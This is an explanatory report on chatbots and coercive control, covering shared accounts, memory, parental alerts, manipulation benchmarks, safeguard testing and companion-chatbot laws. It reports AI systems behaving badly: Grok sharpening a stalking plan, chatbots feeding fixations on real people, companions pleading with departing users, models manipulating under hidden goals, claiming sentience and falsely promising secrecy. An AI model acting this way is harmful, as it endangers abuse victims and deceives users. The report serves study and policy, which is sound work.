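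The freedom to leave a group conversation helps a person less if everyone sees her leave. A quiet exit would let her leave without the product notifying the group, and keep a copy of the conversation in case she later needs a record of what people said. It might spare her an argument that evening, but her family would soon notice that she had stopped replying. If a group controls its members' housing or friendships, a better exit button would barely make leaving easier. These studies also did not test quiet exit.

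OpenAI began retiring ChatGPT group chats on 9 July 2026, and since then nobody has been able to create or join one. Existing chats are read-only in the United Kingdom, while members elsewhere can keep writing as long as OpenAI leaves messaging on. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says the change is meant to simplify the product and doesn't mention safety.

The cousin's relatives can still bring ChatGPT into the argument. The uncle can copy the family's messages into his own account, ask for a summary that favours selling, and paste the answer into the family chat. The cousin would not have agreed to this use of her messages, and she would see the answer but not the request that produced it.

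## When one person uses the product to control another

Someone in a family group chat can read what her relatives post there, but a woman whose husband reads her chatbot conversations may not know that he does. He may be using a password she gave him years ago.

How serious a single act is depends on what else the person does. The eSafety Commissioner's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026) describes coercive control as a pattern of behaviour that "creates fear and denies independence within a relationship". One act rarely reveals the pattern. A man who asks his wife where she has been may be making conversation. If he asks every evening, checks her answer against her phone and goes silent for two days when they don't match, she will soon plan her days around having to answer him.

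Ordinary account security is designed to keep strangers out. It checks whether someone knows the password, holds the phone that receives the code or can open the recovery email, and a controlling husband may pass all three checks. He may also own the laptop and pay for the subscription, so customer service will treat him as the rightful owner. A parent may also have legal authority over a child's account. Many people consider shared access normal. The eSafety Commissioner's *Track, harass, repeat* (2025) found that younger people and people in relationships often accepted that partners should share passwords.

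The usual safety advice can make things worse for a victim of abuse. Blocking an abuser may provoke him, and deleting an app may isolate the victim further, the NZ Herald reported. Changing a password can make an abuser suspect that the victim is hiding something. Safeguards therefore have to work without revealing to the abuser that the victim is using them.

Nobody has a good count of how many people are controlled this way. The eSafety Commissioner cites a survey of more than 4,500 Australian adults in which 51% had experienced some form of abuse through technology, and 37% of those said it came from a current or former partner. That is about one in five of all respondents, but safety surveys tend to cover single incidents and so miss the pattern that defines coercive control.

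### Designing for an abuser who lives there

Designers were working on this problem before chatbots became popular. IBM's *Design Principles to Combat Domestic Abuse* (2020), by Lesley Nuttall, gives the example of a doorbell camera that alerts an abuser when his partner tries to leave the house. Nuttall asks companies to employ diverse design teams, offer understandable privacy choices, counter gaslighting, collect and share only necessary data, and make products simple enough that the most technically confident person doesn't control everyone else.

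IBM's most specific principle is about gaslighting. If someone can turn down the heating remotely and leave no trace, his partner may start to doubt her memory. IBM therefore wanted products to show who did what and when, in a place as easy to find as the main controls. It also noted that one person often manages a service the whole family uses, and suggested letting each member join and leave independently. IBM gave no evidence that products built this way had reduced abuse.

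Six years later, many smart devices still lacked a simple list of who had access, according to the eSafety Commissioner. Researchers had also found that the websites controlling such devices often didn't alert users to login attempts. The regulator recommends "abusability" testing, in which testers examine how easily an abuser could misuse a product, and wants people who have lived through abuse to help design the remedies. In *Design failures make smart cars a new weapon for violent partners*, it asks for connected cars to have access logs that a driver can export as evidence and a way to revoke a former partner's access without contacting him, both of which a chatbot account could also have.

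In November 2025, the UK's online safety regulator published guidance on protecting women and girls (Ofcom, 2025). According to Mondaq's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online*, its measures against stalking and coercive control include stronger account security, grouped privacy settings and location sharing that is off by default. The guidance is voluntary, but Ofcom promises in its *Open letter to industry* to publish a report on companies' progress in May 2027. Refuge, a charity that runs a domestic abuse helpline, welcomed much of the guidance. But in *What does Ofcom's VAWG guidance mean for women and girls*, it objects that the guidance doesn't clearly define safety by design, and doubts that people understand the term "coercive control".

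An earlier study for the UK government, DSIT's *Platform Design and the Risk of Online Violence Against Women and Girls*, drew on interviews with 32 platforms, charities and experts in 2022 and 2023. It found that many safety features rely on users to protect themselves, and that people seldom use some of them because they are awkward or seem pointless. The study covered social media and dating apps and excluded domestic abuse, but this problem is worse at home. A woman whose husband checks her phone can't safely explore the settings menu, so the protection has to be on already.

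### What chatbots add

*Invisible No More*, the March 2026 report by researchers at Durham, Swansea and elsewhere, examines what chatbots change. McGlynn and colleagues compared usage policies with outside tests, interviewed 15 people from women's organisations, technology and law, and discussed a draft at a workshop. They also searched for research on chatbots and violence against women and girls, but of the 2,345 studies they found, only 12 academic studies and four reports by other organisations were relevant. Most of the rest dealt with other subjects, such as biased training data or people's abuse of voice assistants. The 12 academic studies are weak evidence about current products, since six covered Replika and nine used data from 2023 or earlier.

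The team sorted the harms into four overlapping types:

| Type | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-driven | Starts the abuse | A companion continues sexual advances after the user objects |
| Chatbot-enabled | Helps a user abuse someone else | A chatbot advises a man on monitoring his former partner |
| Chatbot-simulated | Acts out abuse with the user | A character takes part in a roleplay of rape |
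| Chatbot-normalising | Excuses or endorses abuse | A companion agrees with a contemptuous remark about women |

The husband's requests for help belong to the second type. The first type includes companion apps that shower new users with affection, discourage other relationships or plead when someone leaves. McGlynn and colleagues compare this conduct to that of abusive partners. Because the tactics are alike, a teenager who gets used to them in an app may be slower to recognise them in a boyfriend. But a companion app doesn't control its user's money, front door or children, and most users can leave it without fear, so "manipulation" usually describes its conduct better than "coercive control".

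McGlynn and colleagues trace the harms to particular design choices. A product built around a relationship makes bad advice sound as if it came from a trusted friend. Tools for creating characters let users write abuse into a character's personality. Live access to a social network lets a chatbot assemble one person's posts, workplace and routine into a guide to her movements. Filters that check one message at a time miss a pattern spread over weeks.

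The team wants companies to treat coercive control as seriously as child safety in their behaviour specifications. It also wants them to test how often their models refuse to help with stalking and similar abuse, including when requests are indirect or escalate gradually, and to publish the results. The team recommends that models weigh the likely consequences of a request instead of waiting for clear proof of bad intent, and that companies refer people to support when a conversation suggests real violence.

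None of this evidence shows how common such abuse is overall. In their report's summary, McGlynn and colleagues call it "already emerging and increasing" and say that chatbots speed up the path to abuse. But they had no counts of cases made the same way at two dates, which they would need to show an increase, and they did not compare stalkers who used chatbots with stalkers who didn't, which they would need to show that chatbots speed up abuse. They cite an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate that people used Grok to generate and share about 3 million abusive images in ten days, but it covers one kind of abuse on one service. Another figure, that sexual roleplay made up over 12% of queries in a million ChatGPT logs, doesn't separate abusive scenes from others. They also did not interview victims, because five months was too short to do so safely, and many victims may not know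 that a chatbot was involved. The true rate could be far higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

### The account on the kitchen tablet

No study in the review measured what happens when couples share a chatbot account, but a shared chat history can show one partner what the other has asked. Suppose a husband and wife use one paid account on a kitchen tablet. One night she asks whether it is normal for a man to check the mileage on his wife's car. By morning, her husband can see the conversation in the sidebar, where the software has automatically titled it "Controlling husband advice".

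Separate profiles would prevent this. Each adult would have their own sign-in, history and memory at no extra charge, and the person who pays would see the bill but no conversations. The NZ Herald reported that Nuttall's work for IBM includes the same idea for couples who share a car or a bank account, with location or spending data limited to the individual user. Household plans need to include separate profiles by default, because if a wife has to ask for one, her husband may ask why.

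An access log in her profile could list each device that had opened it and when. It would show a login she had forgotten on his laptop. It would be less useful if he used her own phone while she slept, although she might still notice an entry at 3 a.m. The product should not notify anyone else when she opens the log. Before she signs out every other device, it should warn her that people using them may notice, because she may prefer to leave his access in place until she is somewhere safe.

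The eSafety Commissioner warns that data can survive on devices and in cloud backups after people think they have deleted it. A deleted chatbot conversation could also survive as a stored memory, a search result or a notification on another screen. Safe deletion would remove all of these at once and leave no "conversation deleted" label.

This seems to conflict with IBM's argument that nobody should be able to erase all evidence of an action, but the product can mostly avoid the conflict by treating conversations and account changes differently. It can let the wife delete what she wrote without a trace while keeping a record, which her husband can't delete, of when he signed in or changed a setting. She may also want to keep some conversations as evidence, so the product should let her export them to a place she chooses before she deletes them. It shouldn't automatically save a copy to the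 family's shared cloud folder, where her husband could read it.

### A chatbot that remembers too much

Clearing the chat history doesn't help if the chatbot repeats what was in it. Suppose the wife has asked about the rent on one-bedroom flats and about changing her daughter's school. Three weeks later, her husband uses the same account to ask for weekend ideas, and the chatbot suggests viewing a few flats. He has now learned that she plans to leave, even though he wasn't trying to find out.

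A separate memory for each profile removes most of this risk, but some couples will keep sharing a profile. For them, the product could store nothing about abuse, separation, legal advice or a new address unless the user explicitly asks it to. It could also avoid raising these subjects first. This would inconvenience some users, such as a woman going through an ordinary divorce, who would have to explain her situation again each time.

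The software has to recognise a sensitive conversation in order to leave it out of memory, but a label such as "possible domestic abuse" on the account would reveal as much as the conversation did. The product can use the label to decide what to store and then discard the label. It should never let the label influence advertisements or suggested questions, because an advertisement for a divorce lawyer on a shared tablet could start an argument.

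### Only one side of the story

A controlling partner can benefit from a chatbot without access to anyone else's account. A husband can tell his chatbot that his wife is unstable and wastes money, then ask for a firm message saying that he will manage her wages from now on. If the model accepts his description, it writes the message and makes him feel that a neutral judge agrees with him. McGlynn and colleagues report that the magazine Futurism identified at least ten cases in which chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, had fed a user's fixation on a real person. Some of those users went on to harass or abuse that person.

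A better reply would acknowledge that the model has heard only his account. It could decline to diagnose her and ask how she would describe the quarrel about money. It could then help him write that he is worried about the overdraft and would like to go through the bills together, but it should not help him take her wages.

The same reply could seriously harm his wife. If she writes that he takes her pay and decides who she can see, asking her to consider his point of view repeats what he tells her. But the model has only her account too, and an abusive man may sincerely describe himself as the victim.

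The model can base its response on what its help would do, without deciding who is telling the truth. It can freely give any user advice on opening a bank account, contacting a friend or finding a support service, because this gives the user more freedom and does little damage if their story is false. It can be stricter about requests for help restricting another adult's money, movements or friendships, whoever is asking, because that help could do great damage if the story is false and is hard to justify even if it is true.

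### Requests to watch someone

The rule also helps with requests involving surveillance. A chatbot can explain how users can check their own phones for unwanted tracking, but it should refuse to work out where a private individual will be on Thursday evening. In the tests that McGlynn and colleagues describe, however, Grok searched public schedules and social media profiles to make its stalking plan more specific after investigators named a classmate's university and said she was an athlete.

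Each part of such a request may look harmless, since people look up match times and workplaces every day. A safeguard therefore has to assess the whole conversation and detect when the answers together reveal one person's routine. It will sometimes be wrong and might refuse a daughter arranging a surprise party, but she has other ways to find out when her mother finishes work.

Some victims have no connection with the product. In a US case from the same report, a court convicted a stalker who had put a former friend's personal details into chatbots on two character platforms. The chatbots posed as her and invited men to her home, and strangers pulled into her driveway. A platform could scan new characters for home addresses and private people's details before publishing them. It also needs a reporting form that people can use without an account, and someone who can remove a character within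 hours.

Chatbots often need to take more care when they refer people to support services. Emma Pickering of Refuge told McGlynn and colleagues that chatbots had begun sending people to its helpline without checking whether it was the right organisation for them. Calls rose considerably, but many callers needed a different service, and staff had to spend time redirecting them. A chatbot could first ask one or two questions, such as which country the user is in and whether the danger comes from a partner, a parent or a stranger. It should also ask whether it is safe to display the number on the device they are using.

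### Parental tools turned to control

Parental controls are designed to give one person power over another's account. Most parents use them out of ordinary concern, but the same controls would appeal to a parent who wants to know everything a 16-year-old thinks, and might appeal to a man who has put his wife's phone under the family's child settings.

The best protection is to limit what parental controls can do. OpenAI's alerts to parents leave out the conversation, so a controlling father learns less from them than he would from a full transcript. Teenagers should be able to see every setting a parent has chosen. If a parent blocks the chatbot at night, the locked screen should still show a crisis line. An adult who has been placed in the child settings should be able to leave them by proving her age to the company, without the approval of whoever put her there.

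Unlinking the accounts can still be dangerous. ChatGPT tells the parent when a teenager does so. This makes sense if a 13-year-old is trying to avoid bedtime, but it is a bad rule for a child who is afraid of that parent. A company could have a trained person review such cases before notifying anyone, though it would first have to give the child a way to explain why they want to unlink.

### When the parent is the danger

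Suppose a 15-year-old boy tells a chatbot that he has been thinking about suicide. He adds that his father hits him and would be furious to learn that he had told anyone. The father's account is the one linked to the boy's, so any alert would go to the father.

An alert could save the boy's life if the father is in fact frightened for him and takes him to a doctor. If the boy's account is true, it could lead to a beating and the loss of his phone. Leaving out the conversation wouldn't protect him, because the father would demand to know what he had said. Let p be the chance that the boy's account is true, G the good that an alert to a safe parent does, and H the harm that an alert to a violent one does. Alerting the father is better than alerting nobody only if

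(1 − p) × G > p × H, which means p < G ÷ (G + H)

If the harm is three times the good, the company should alert him only when it thinks there is less than a one in four chance that the boy is telling the truth. Nobody can measure either precisely, but whenever the harm is greater than the good, the threshold is below a half. The company would therefore need evidence that the boy was lying, and a transcript will rarely provide it.

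Another adult may be a much better person to alert than the boy's father. OpenAI already lets adult users nominate a trusted contact, and a version for teenagers could let the boy name an aunt or a school counsellor when he sets up his account. But he might not have named anyone, or the aunt might ring his father to ask what is going on. His mother may not be safe to tell either, since she may also be afraid of his father. The chatbot should ask the boy who is safe to tell now, and show him the message before sending it.

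Human review takes longer, but a person can judge context that a classifier handles badly. A child who writes "My dad will kill me" usually doesn't mean it literally. A reviewer who reads the earlier messages can often tell when the threat is real, hold back the alert to the father and look for another adult to contact. Because OpenAI's reviewers already assess a case before the company alerts a parent, they could also check for signs of violence at home. They would need training in child protection and knowledge of local services. Even then, they would be guessing about a household they can't see, and a visit from the police or a social worker could reveal to the father that his son had talked.

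Sending no alert keeps the boy's trust and avoids provoking his father, but it leaves a suicidal child alone with a chatbot. The chatbot can still ask whether he is safe now, give him contact details for a crisis line and a child protection service, and help him work out what to say to a teacher. If he doesn't contact any of them, nobody who could help will know he is suicidal.

The least bad order is probably to hold back the alert to the father, send the case to a reviewer at once, and ask the boy which adult he trusts. The company should call emergency services without his agreement only if his life seems to be in immediate danger. Nobody has measured these risks, so this order is a judgement, and a child protection specialist might reasonably involve the police earlier or later. Whatever the order, the chatbot must not promise to keep a secret that the company may have to disclose. ChatGPT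 made such a promise in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

Withholding an alert should also leave the father's settings page unchanged. If the page showed "1 alert withheld", he would know that his son had said something about him.

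## Testing whether a safeguard works

Suppose the maker of the companion app deletes "a little clingy" from the system prompt and announces that the character no longer pleads with people who say goodnight. To check this, a tester could send the app a fixed list of goodbyes, or play a lonely user for an hour before saying goodnight. She could also randomly assign half of a group of volunteers to the new version and the rest to the old one. If she worked for the company, she could count the pleas in real conversations.

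| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | How models compare on identical messages | What happens late in a long conversation, or how often users send such messages |
| Simulated users | Whether replies change as a conversation goes on | Whether a real person would write those messages or be affected by the replies |
| Randomised trials with people | Whether a product or safeguard changes what people believe or do | Rare or slow harms, and harms too serious to risk in an experiment |
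| Real conversations | How often something happens in ordinary use | What caused it, or what the user did afterwards |

### Fixed prompts

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 660 fixed prompts that test models for dark patterns. The animated dog that barked at manipulative replies took its five categories from this set, which also tests for "user retention", defined here as fostering a false sense of friendship. The researchers wrote examples by hand, had language models produce more, and reviewed the results. Each of 14 models answered every prompt once, and three AI graders judged whether the answer contained the dark pattern being tested.

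On average, 48% of the answers in this test were manipulative. The rate was 79% for sneaking, which here meant changing the meaning of a text the user wanted summarised or rephrased, and 13% for sycophancy. The models tested are now obsolete. The 48% also doesn't estimate how common manipulation is in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke it.

A successor, *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), expands the test to ten categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and covers nearly 40 models, most of them from 2025. The average rate was about 28% in Chinese and 29% in English, but the rate for user retention still exceeded 70% in both languages.

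Most of the drop from 48% to 29% may come from the change of test rather than from progress. Llama 3 70B, a downloadable model whose weights don't change, scored 61% on the first test and 30% in English on the second. Scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing models on the same test. On the second test, English averages ranged from 12% for a version of Claude Opus 4 to 44% for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

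A model's measured manipulation rate also depends on how the test counts refusals. Liu and colleagues excluded them. If a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts and manipulates in 15 of the other 60 answers, its rate is 25% under this rule and 15% if refusals count as safe answers.

Kran and colleagues could not test the private system prompts that companies add to their chatbots. This is a serious gap for the companion app, because a rented model might pass all 660 test prompts and still plead with users once the app's maker has instructed it to be clingy.

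### Simulated users in long conversations

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested ten finished products. Its July 2026 report, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), covers six general chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini; three companion chatbots (Character.AI, Replika and Nomi); and Arya, the chatbot of the fringe social network Gab.

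Two analysts played three kinds of user: one who was curious and aggrieved, one who already held extremist views, and one who wanted to act on such views. They played each user in conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Every conversation had up to ten messages, beginning with two standard ones, after which the analysts followed a loose script and improvised. This produced 18 conversations per product and about 1,800 replies in total. Both analysts scored each reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk), then discussed their disagreements.

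Risk depended far more on the product than on what the user said. Across the nine mainstream products, the average risk score stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 regardless of the subject or how extreme the user was. The averages for individual products ranged from 1.1 for Claude to 2.2 for Replika and Nomi, and reached 4.2 for Arya. Of Arya's 180 replies, 162 scored 4 or more, meaning they clearly reinforced harmful beliefs or did worse. The mainstream products gave 54 such replies, about one in 30. Dukić and colleagues had expected the products to respond more firmly to users who wanted to act on their views, but found that they did not.

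Companions averaged 2.0 and mainstream general chatbots 1.5. Part of this gap may exist because the researchers configured the companions as loyal friends who were "edgy" and "judgement-free", rather than using their default personalities.

Average risk on the mainstream products also rose from 1.6 at the first message to 2.1 at the tenth, with the steepest rise on Nomi. This is consistent with safeguards weakening over a conversation. But the analysts could press harder wherever a product had responded poorly, so the later messages may also have been more difficult to handle safely.

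A language model can play the user much more cheaply. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had Kimi K2 play people with conspiracy theories, delusions or mania in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Half took place on ChatGPT's website, where research assistants pasted in the messages. The other half used OpenAI's developer API and models that OpenAI offers for studying ChatGPT's behaviour.

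GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and the website did worse, so testers can't simply apply a correction to API results. The simulated user was also not always believable. In one conversation, it kept typing while claiming to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital, and ChatGPT went along with this.

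### Randomised trials with people

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers measured attempts at manipulation separately from their results, because a guilt trip can fail and a person can change her mind without being manipulated. They randomly divided the participants into three groups. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics with one of these groups. For the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The third group read one-sided information cards.

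An AI grader counted manipulation attempts by checking the policy discussions for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when the model was given only the goal.

The researchers recorded people's views before and after, and whether they would then act on them, for example by signing a petition or staking part of a bonus payment. On policy, both versions of Gemini changed views more than the cards did, but the version with manipulative instructions did no better than the other. On investments, the version with those instructions strengthened existing views more often, but was no better at reversing them or getting people to stake money. On supplements, it reversed more people's views than the other version or the cards.

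More than tripling the number of manipulation attempts often made no detectable difference to the outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, but they may not have caused this, because the model may have tried guilt on people who were already resisting.

Removing most of a model's guilt trips stops something objectionable, but it may not change what users end up doing. Outcome measures can also mislead, because they count every change of mind, including those that followed a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call what these measures capture "persuasive efficacy".

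Results in one country or subject did not reliably predict results in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. The study did not cover companionship, romance or mental health, and researchers cannot ethically expose people to serious harm. Gemini had a hidden goal in both chat groups, so the 8.8% does not measure how often it manipulates people without one.

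To test a safeguard this way, researchers need to randomise the safeguard itself, as they did with the warning banners and the barking dog. Most such trials last minutes. The trial by OpenAI and MIT lasted four weeks, which is still short compared with a two-year attachment to a companion.

### Real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of how Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, used 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers protected users' privacy by working from the ratings and from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

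About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Claude had usually validated what the user already believed, and rarely invented something outright. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

The overall rate depends heavily on what people use the product for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. A companion app would likely have a higher overall rate because few of its conversations are about code.

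Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

The researchers could examine only one conversation at a time, so they would miss dependence that grew over months. The study also measures risks to Claude's users, not to the people around them, and its screening removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. The figures might therefore exclude a husband who wants to make his wife doubt her memory.

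Rates alone don't show whether a safeguard helped. In conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the models, the users or a change in who sends feedback. A provider could avoid this problem by switching on a new safeguard for a random half of accounts and comparing the two halves.

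Outsiders rarely have access to such data, but they can ask users for their logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses conversations from 19 people who say that chatbots harmed them psychologically. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and this was much more common in longer conversations. Because the study sought out people who reported harm, the 21.2% figure is not an estimate for ordinary users. The logs could still help testers write more believable simulated users.

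### What a clean result proves

Suppose the companion app's maker tests 300 goodbyes and gets no pleas. If the true rate of pleading is p, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

A perfect score is therefore still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, a million sensitive conversations would include about 10,000 failures. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so a company needs about 30,000 clean trials to claim fewer than one failure in 10,000.

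The trials must also be independent of each other. In the radicalisation study, neither ChatGPT nor Claude gave a high-risk reply out of 180, but those replies came from only 18 conversations per product, and a chatbot that starts a conversation well is likely to continue in the same way. If the conversation is the unit, up to about 15% of such conversations could still contain a high-risk reply. If all 180 replies were independent, the upper limit would be 1.7% of replies.

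Even 30,000 independent trials prove little if they don't resemble real use, for example if every goodbye follows a few lines of small talk.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's minimum standard currently requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, according to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. A product that only just met this standard would still miss one in 20. To show with 95% confidence that a product meets the standard, a tester would need 59 independent disclosures without a miss.

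### AI graders

Researchers can't read 1.5 million conversations themselves, so they often use one model to grade another. All three of DarkBench's graders were among the 14 models it tested. Kran and colleagues found that its Gemini grader judged brand bias in Gemini's answers more leniently than the other two did. Using several graders reduces the effect of this leniency but doesn't correct mistakes they all make.

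Researchers usually check the grader against people, who may not agree with each other. In the ChatGPT study, two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other. GPT-5 may be a good grader, or it may just be more consistent than the two research assistants. Kirgis and colleagues reached the same main conclusions whichever grader they used, which is more reassuring than the correlation.

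Published agreement figures can also overstate how accurate a model's ratings are. In Anthropic's study, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. On a four-level scale, that counts a severe case rated "moderate" as agreement, and that mistake matters most for an estimate as small as 0.076%. A more useful check would have people grade a large sample of the conversations the model rated "severe" and another of those it rated "moderate".

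### Updates and training targets

Test results can go out of date within weeks. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with those of a test from August. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as protective behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same.

New versions can also be worse, so a provider needs to repeat its tests after every update, including a change to the system prompt. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things when asked. In August 2025, even the most cautious model had tried in about a quarter of cases on clearly harmful topics. They found that the newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro complied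 with nearly every request.

Kran and colleagues suggest training models on DarkBench to remove dark patterns. This might well work, but a developer who does it can no longer use the same prompts as a test. A companion chatbot trained on "I'm going to bed" may learn to let that user go but still plead with a user to stay when they type "alarm's at six, ugh". Common Sense Media also warns that a company can improve its benchmark score without removing the underlying harm. Testers can guard against this by keeping some prompts secret, writing new ones after training, and checking whether the score improves on those too.

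### What a provider should publish

For outsiders to check a claim about a safeguard, the provider should publish:

- the product version, the test dates, and the system prompt, memory and age settings in use
- its definition of a failure, with sample prompts and replies
- the number and length of independent conversations, and the number of failures and refusals
- who or what graded the replies, and how often people agreed about the failures
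- the failure rate in real conversations, broken down by topic, language and age group
- a dated log of updates that could change the results

Outsiders also need a way to run their own tests. Kirgis and colleagues ask companies to provide an API that behaves like the app. Testers need permission as well, since OpenAI's usage policy forbids unsolicited safety testing. They also need test accounts with every protection already active, to avoid a dispute over timing like the one that followed the ChatGPT for Teens audit. The secret prompts and users' conversations should stay private, though an independent auditor could inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

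The companion app's maker could then report, for example, that the character pleaded after a goodbye in 12 of 3,000 separate test conversations with the current version, a rate of 0.4% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 0.7%). A charity could check this by saying goodnight in 300 separate conversations under the same conditions, and should expect about one plea. If it got ten, either the claim was wrong or the app had changed.

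## Laws that require or forbid particular designs

Legislators could respond in several ways to companion apps that send messages urging users to stay when they say goodnight. They could ban such messages, require the app to remind users that it is software, or keep people under 18 off the app. They could also require the company to take reasonable care that its product doesn't hurt anyone, or let users sue if it hurts them. Legislators have tried or proposed all of these measures, and most of the new American rules would protect minors more than adults.

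### Banned techniques

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, but only if they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A second ban, on exploiting people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, has the same harm threshold. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

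The goodnight message would probably fall below that threshold, since ten minutes of lost sleep is not significant harm. The Act's preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, so a year of late nights might qualify, but a regulator would have to show that the pleas caused the harm. BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, objected to an early draft that left out economic harm, and the final preamble mentions financial interests. Some threshold is hard to avoid, because without one the ban would cover much ordinary advertising.

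The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop companion chatbots from using certain techniques to start or prolong an emotional relationship. The law lists these techniques and applies whether or not they cause harm. They include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete an account; encouraging isolation from family or friends; urging secrecy from parents; imitating a romantic partner; and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

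These protections apply only to minors. The woman is an adult, so the same app could keep telling her that nights are lonely without her.

The list also doesn't fully match the experimental evidence. Its clause on goodbyes covers only feigned distress, so it misses the tactic that kept people longest in the Jessie experiment, which was to hint that there was one more thing to say. A prosecutor could invoke the clause on statements "designed to discourage taking breaks", but a company would reply that the chatbot had only mentioned something interesting.

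China's internet regulator went further in its draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft barred providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users of any age who wanted to leave. It also required providers to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user expressed an intention to die by suicide.

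### Three replies to a poem

Washington's list includes "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". Suppose a 15-year-old shows her companion app a fairly ordinary poem about her dog. The app could reply in any of three ways.

| Reply | Is the praise excessive? | Is it designed to foster attachment or prolong use? |
|---|---|---|
| "The line about the empty bowl is the strongest. The last verse repeats the first." | No | No |
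| "This is one of the most beautiful poems I've ever read." | Probably | The reply alone doesn't show it |
| "Nobody else writes to me like this. Read me one more before you go?" | Arguably | Very likely |

The first reply is plainly lawful. The third is the easiest to act against, but the clause on discouraging breaks would probably cover it even without the praise. The clause on praise therefore makes the most difference to the second reply, where it is hardest to apply.

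A law that covers only products "designed" to create attachment is hard to apply. A model that learned from users' ratings to call every poem beautiful may flatter a teenager even though nobody at the company wanted her to become attached. If the company compared several versions and kept the most flattering one because teenagers stayed longer, its records would show that. An attorney general can demand those records, but a parent who has only a screenshot lacks that evidence.

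Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*, written while the bill was pending, objects that such standards are subjective. That criticism is fair when the clause is applied to one reply, but weaker when it is applied to several hundred. An investigator could have teachers sort 400 poems into strong and weak ones, then submit them all to the chatbot from a teenager's account. If the chatbot calls the weak poems beautiful about as often as the strong ones, its praise has little to do with their quality. This would show that the praise is excessive, but not what its purpose is.

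Because the law requires reasonable measures, one gushing reply wouldn't be a violation by itself. A company would have a good defence if it had run this test, found a problem and retrained its model, but a poor one if it had never checked. The clause may be most useful for giving companies a reason to check.

### Required features

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, mostly requires features and doesn't restrict a chatbot's conversational tactics, such as pleading with a user who says goodnight. A company must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users it knows to be minors, it must also provide break reminders and take measures against sexually explicit images.

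Oregon and Washington followed in March 2026 with laws that differ in ways that affect design. The table draws on the clause-by-clause chart in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) and on the California and Washington statutes.

| | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Notice that the companion is an AI | If a reasonable person would be misled | If a reasonable person would think it human | Always, at the start and every three hours |
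| Whose age triggers extra protection | Users the company knows are minors | Users it knows or has reason to believe are minors | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors |
| Reminders for minors | AI notice and break reminder every three hours | AI notice and break reminder every three hours | AI notice at the start and every hour, no break reminder |
| Crisis protocol | Referral to a crisis service | Referral, then further intervention if the user stays in distress | Referral, with eating disorders included |

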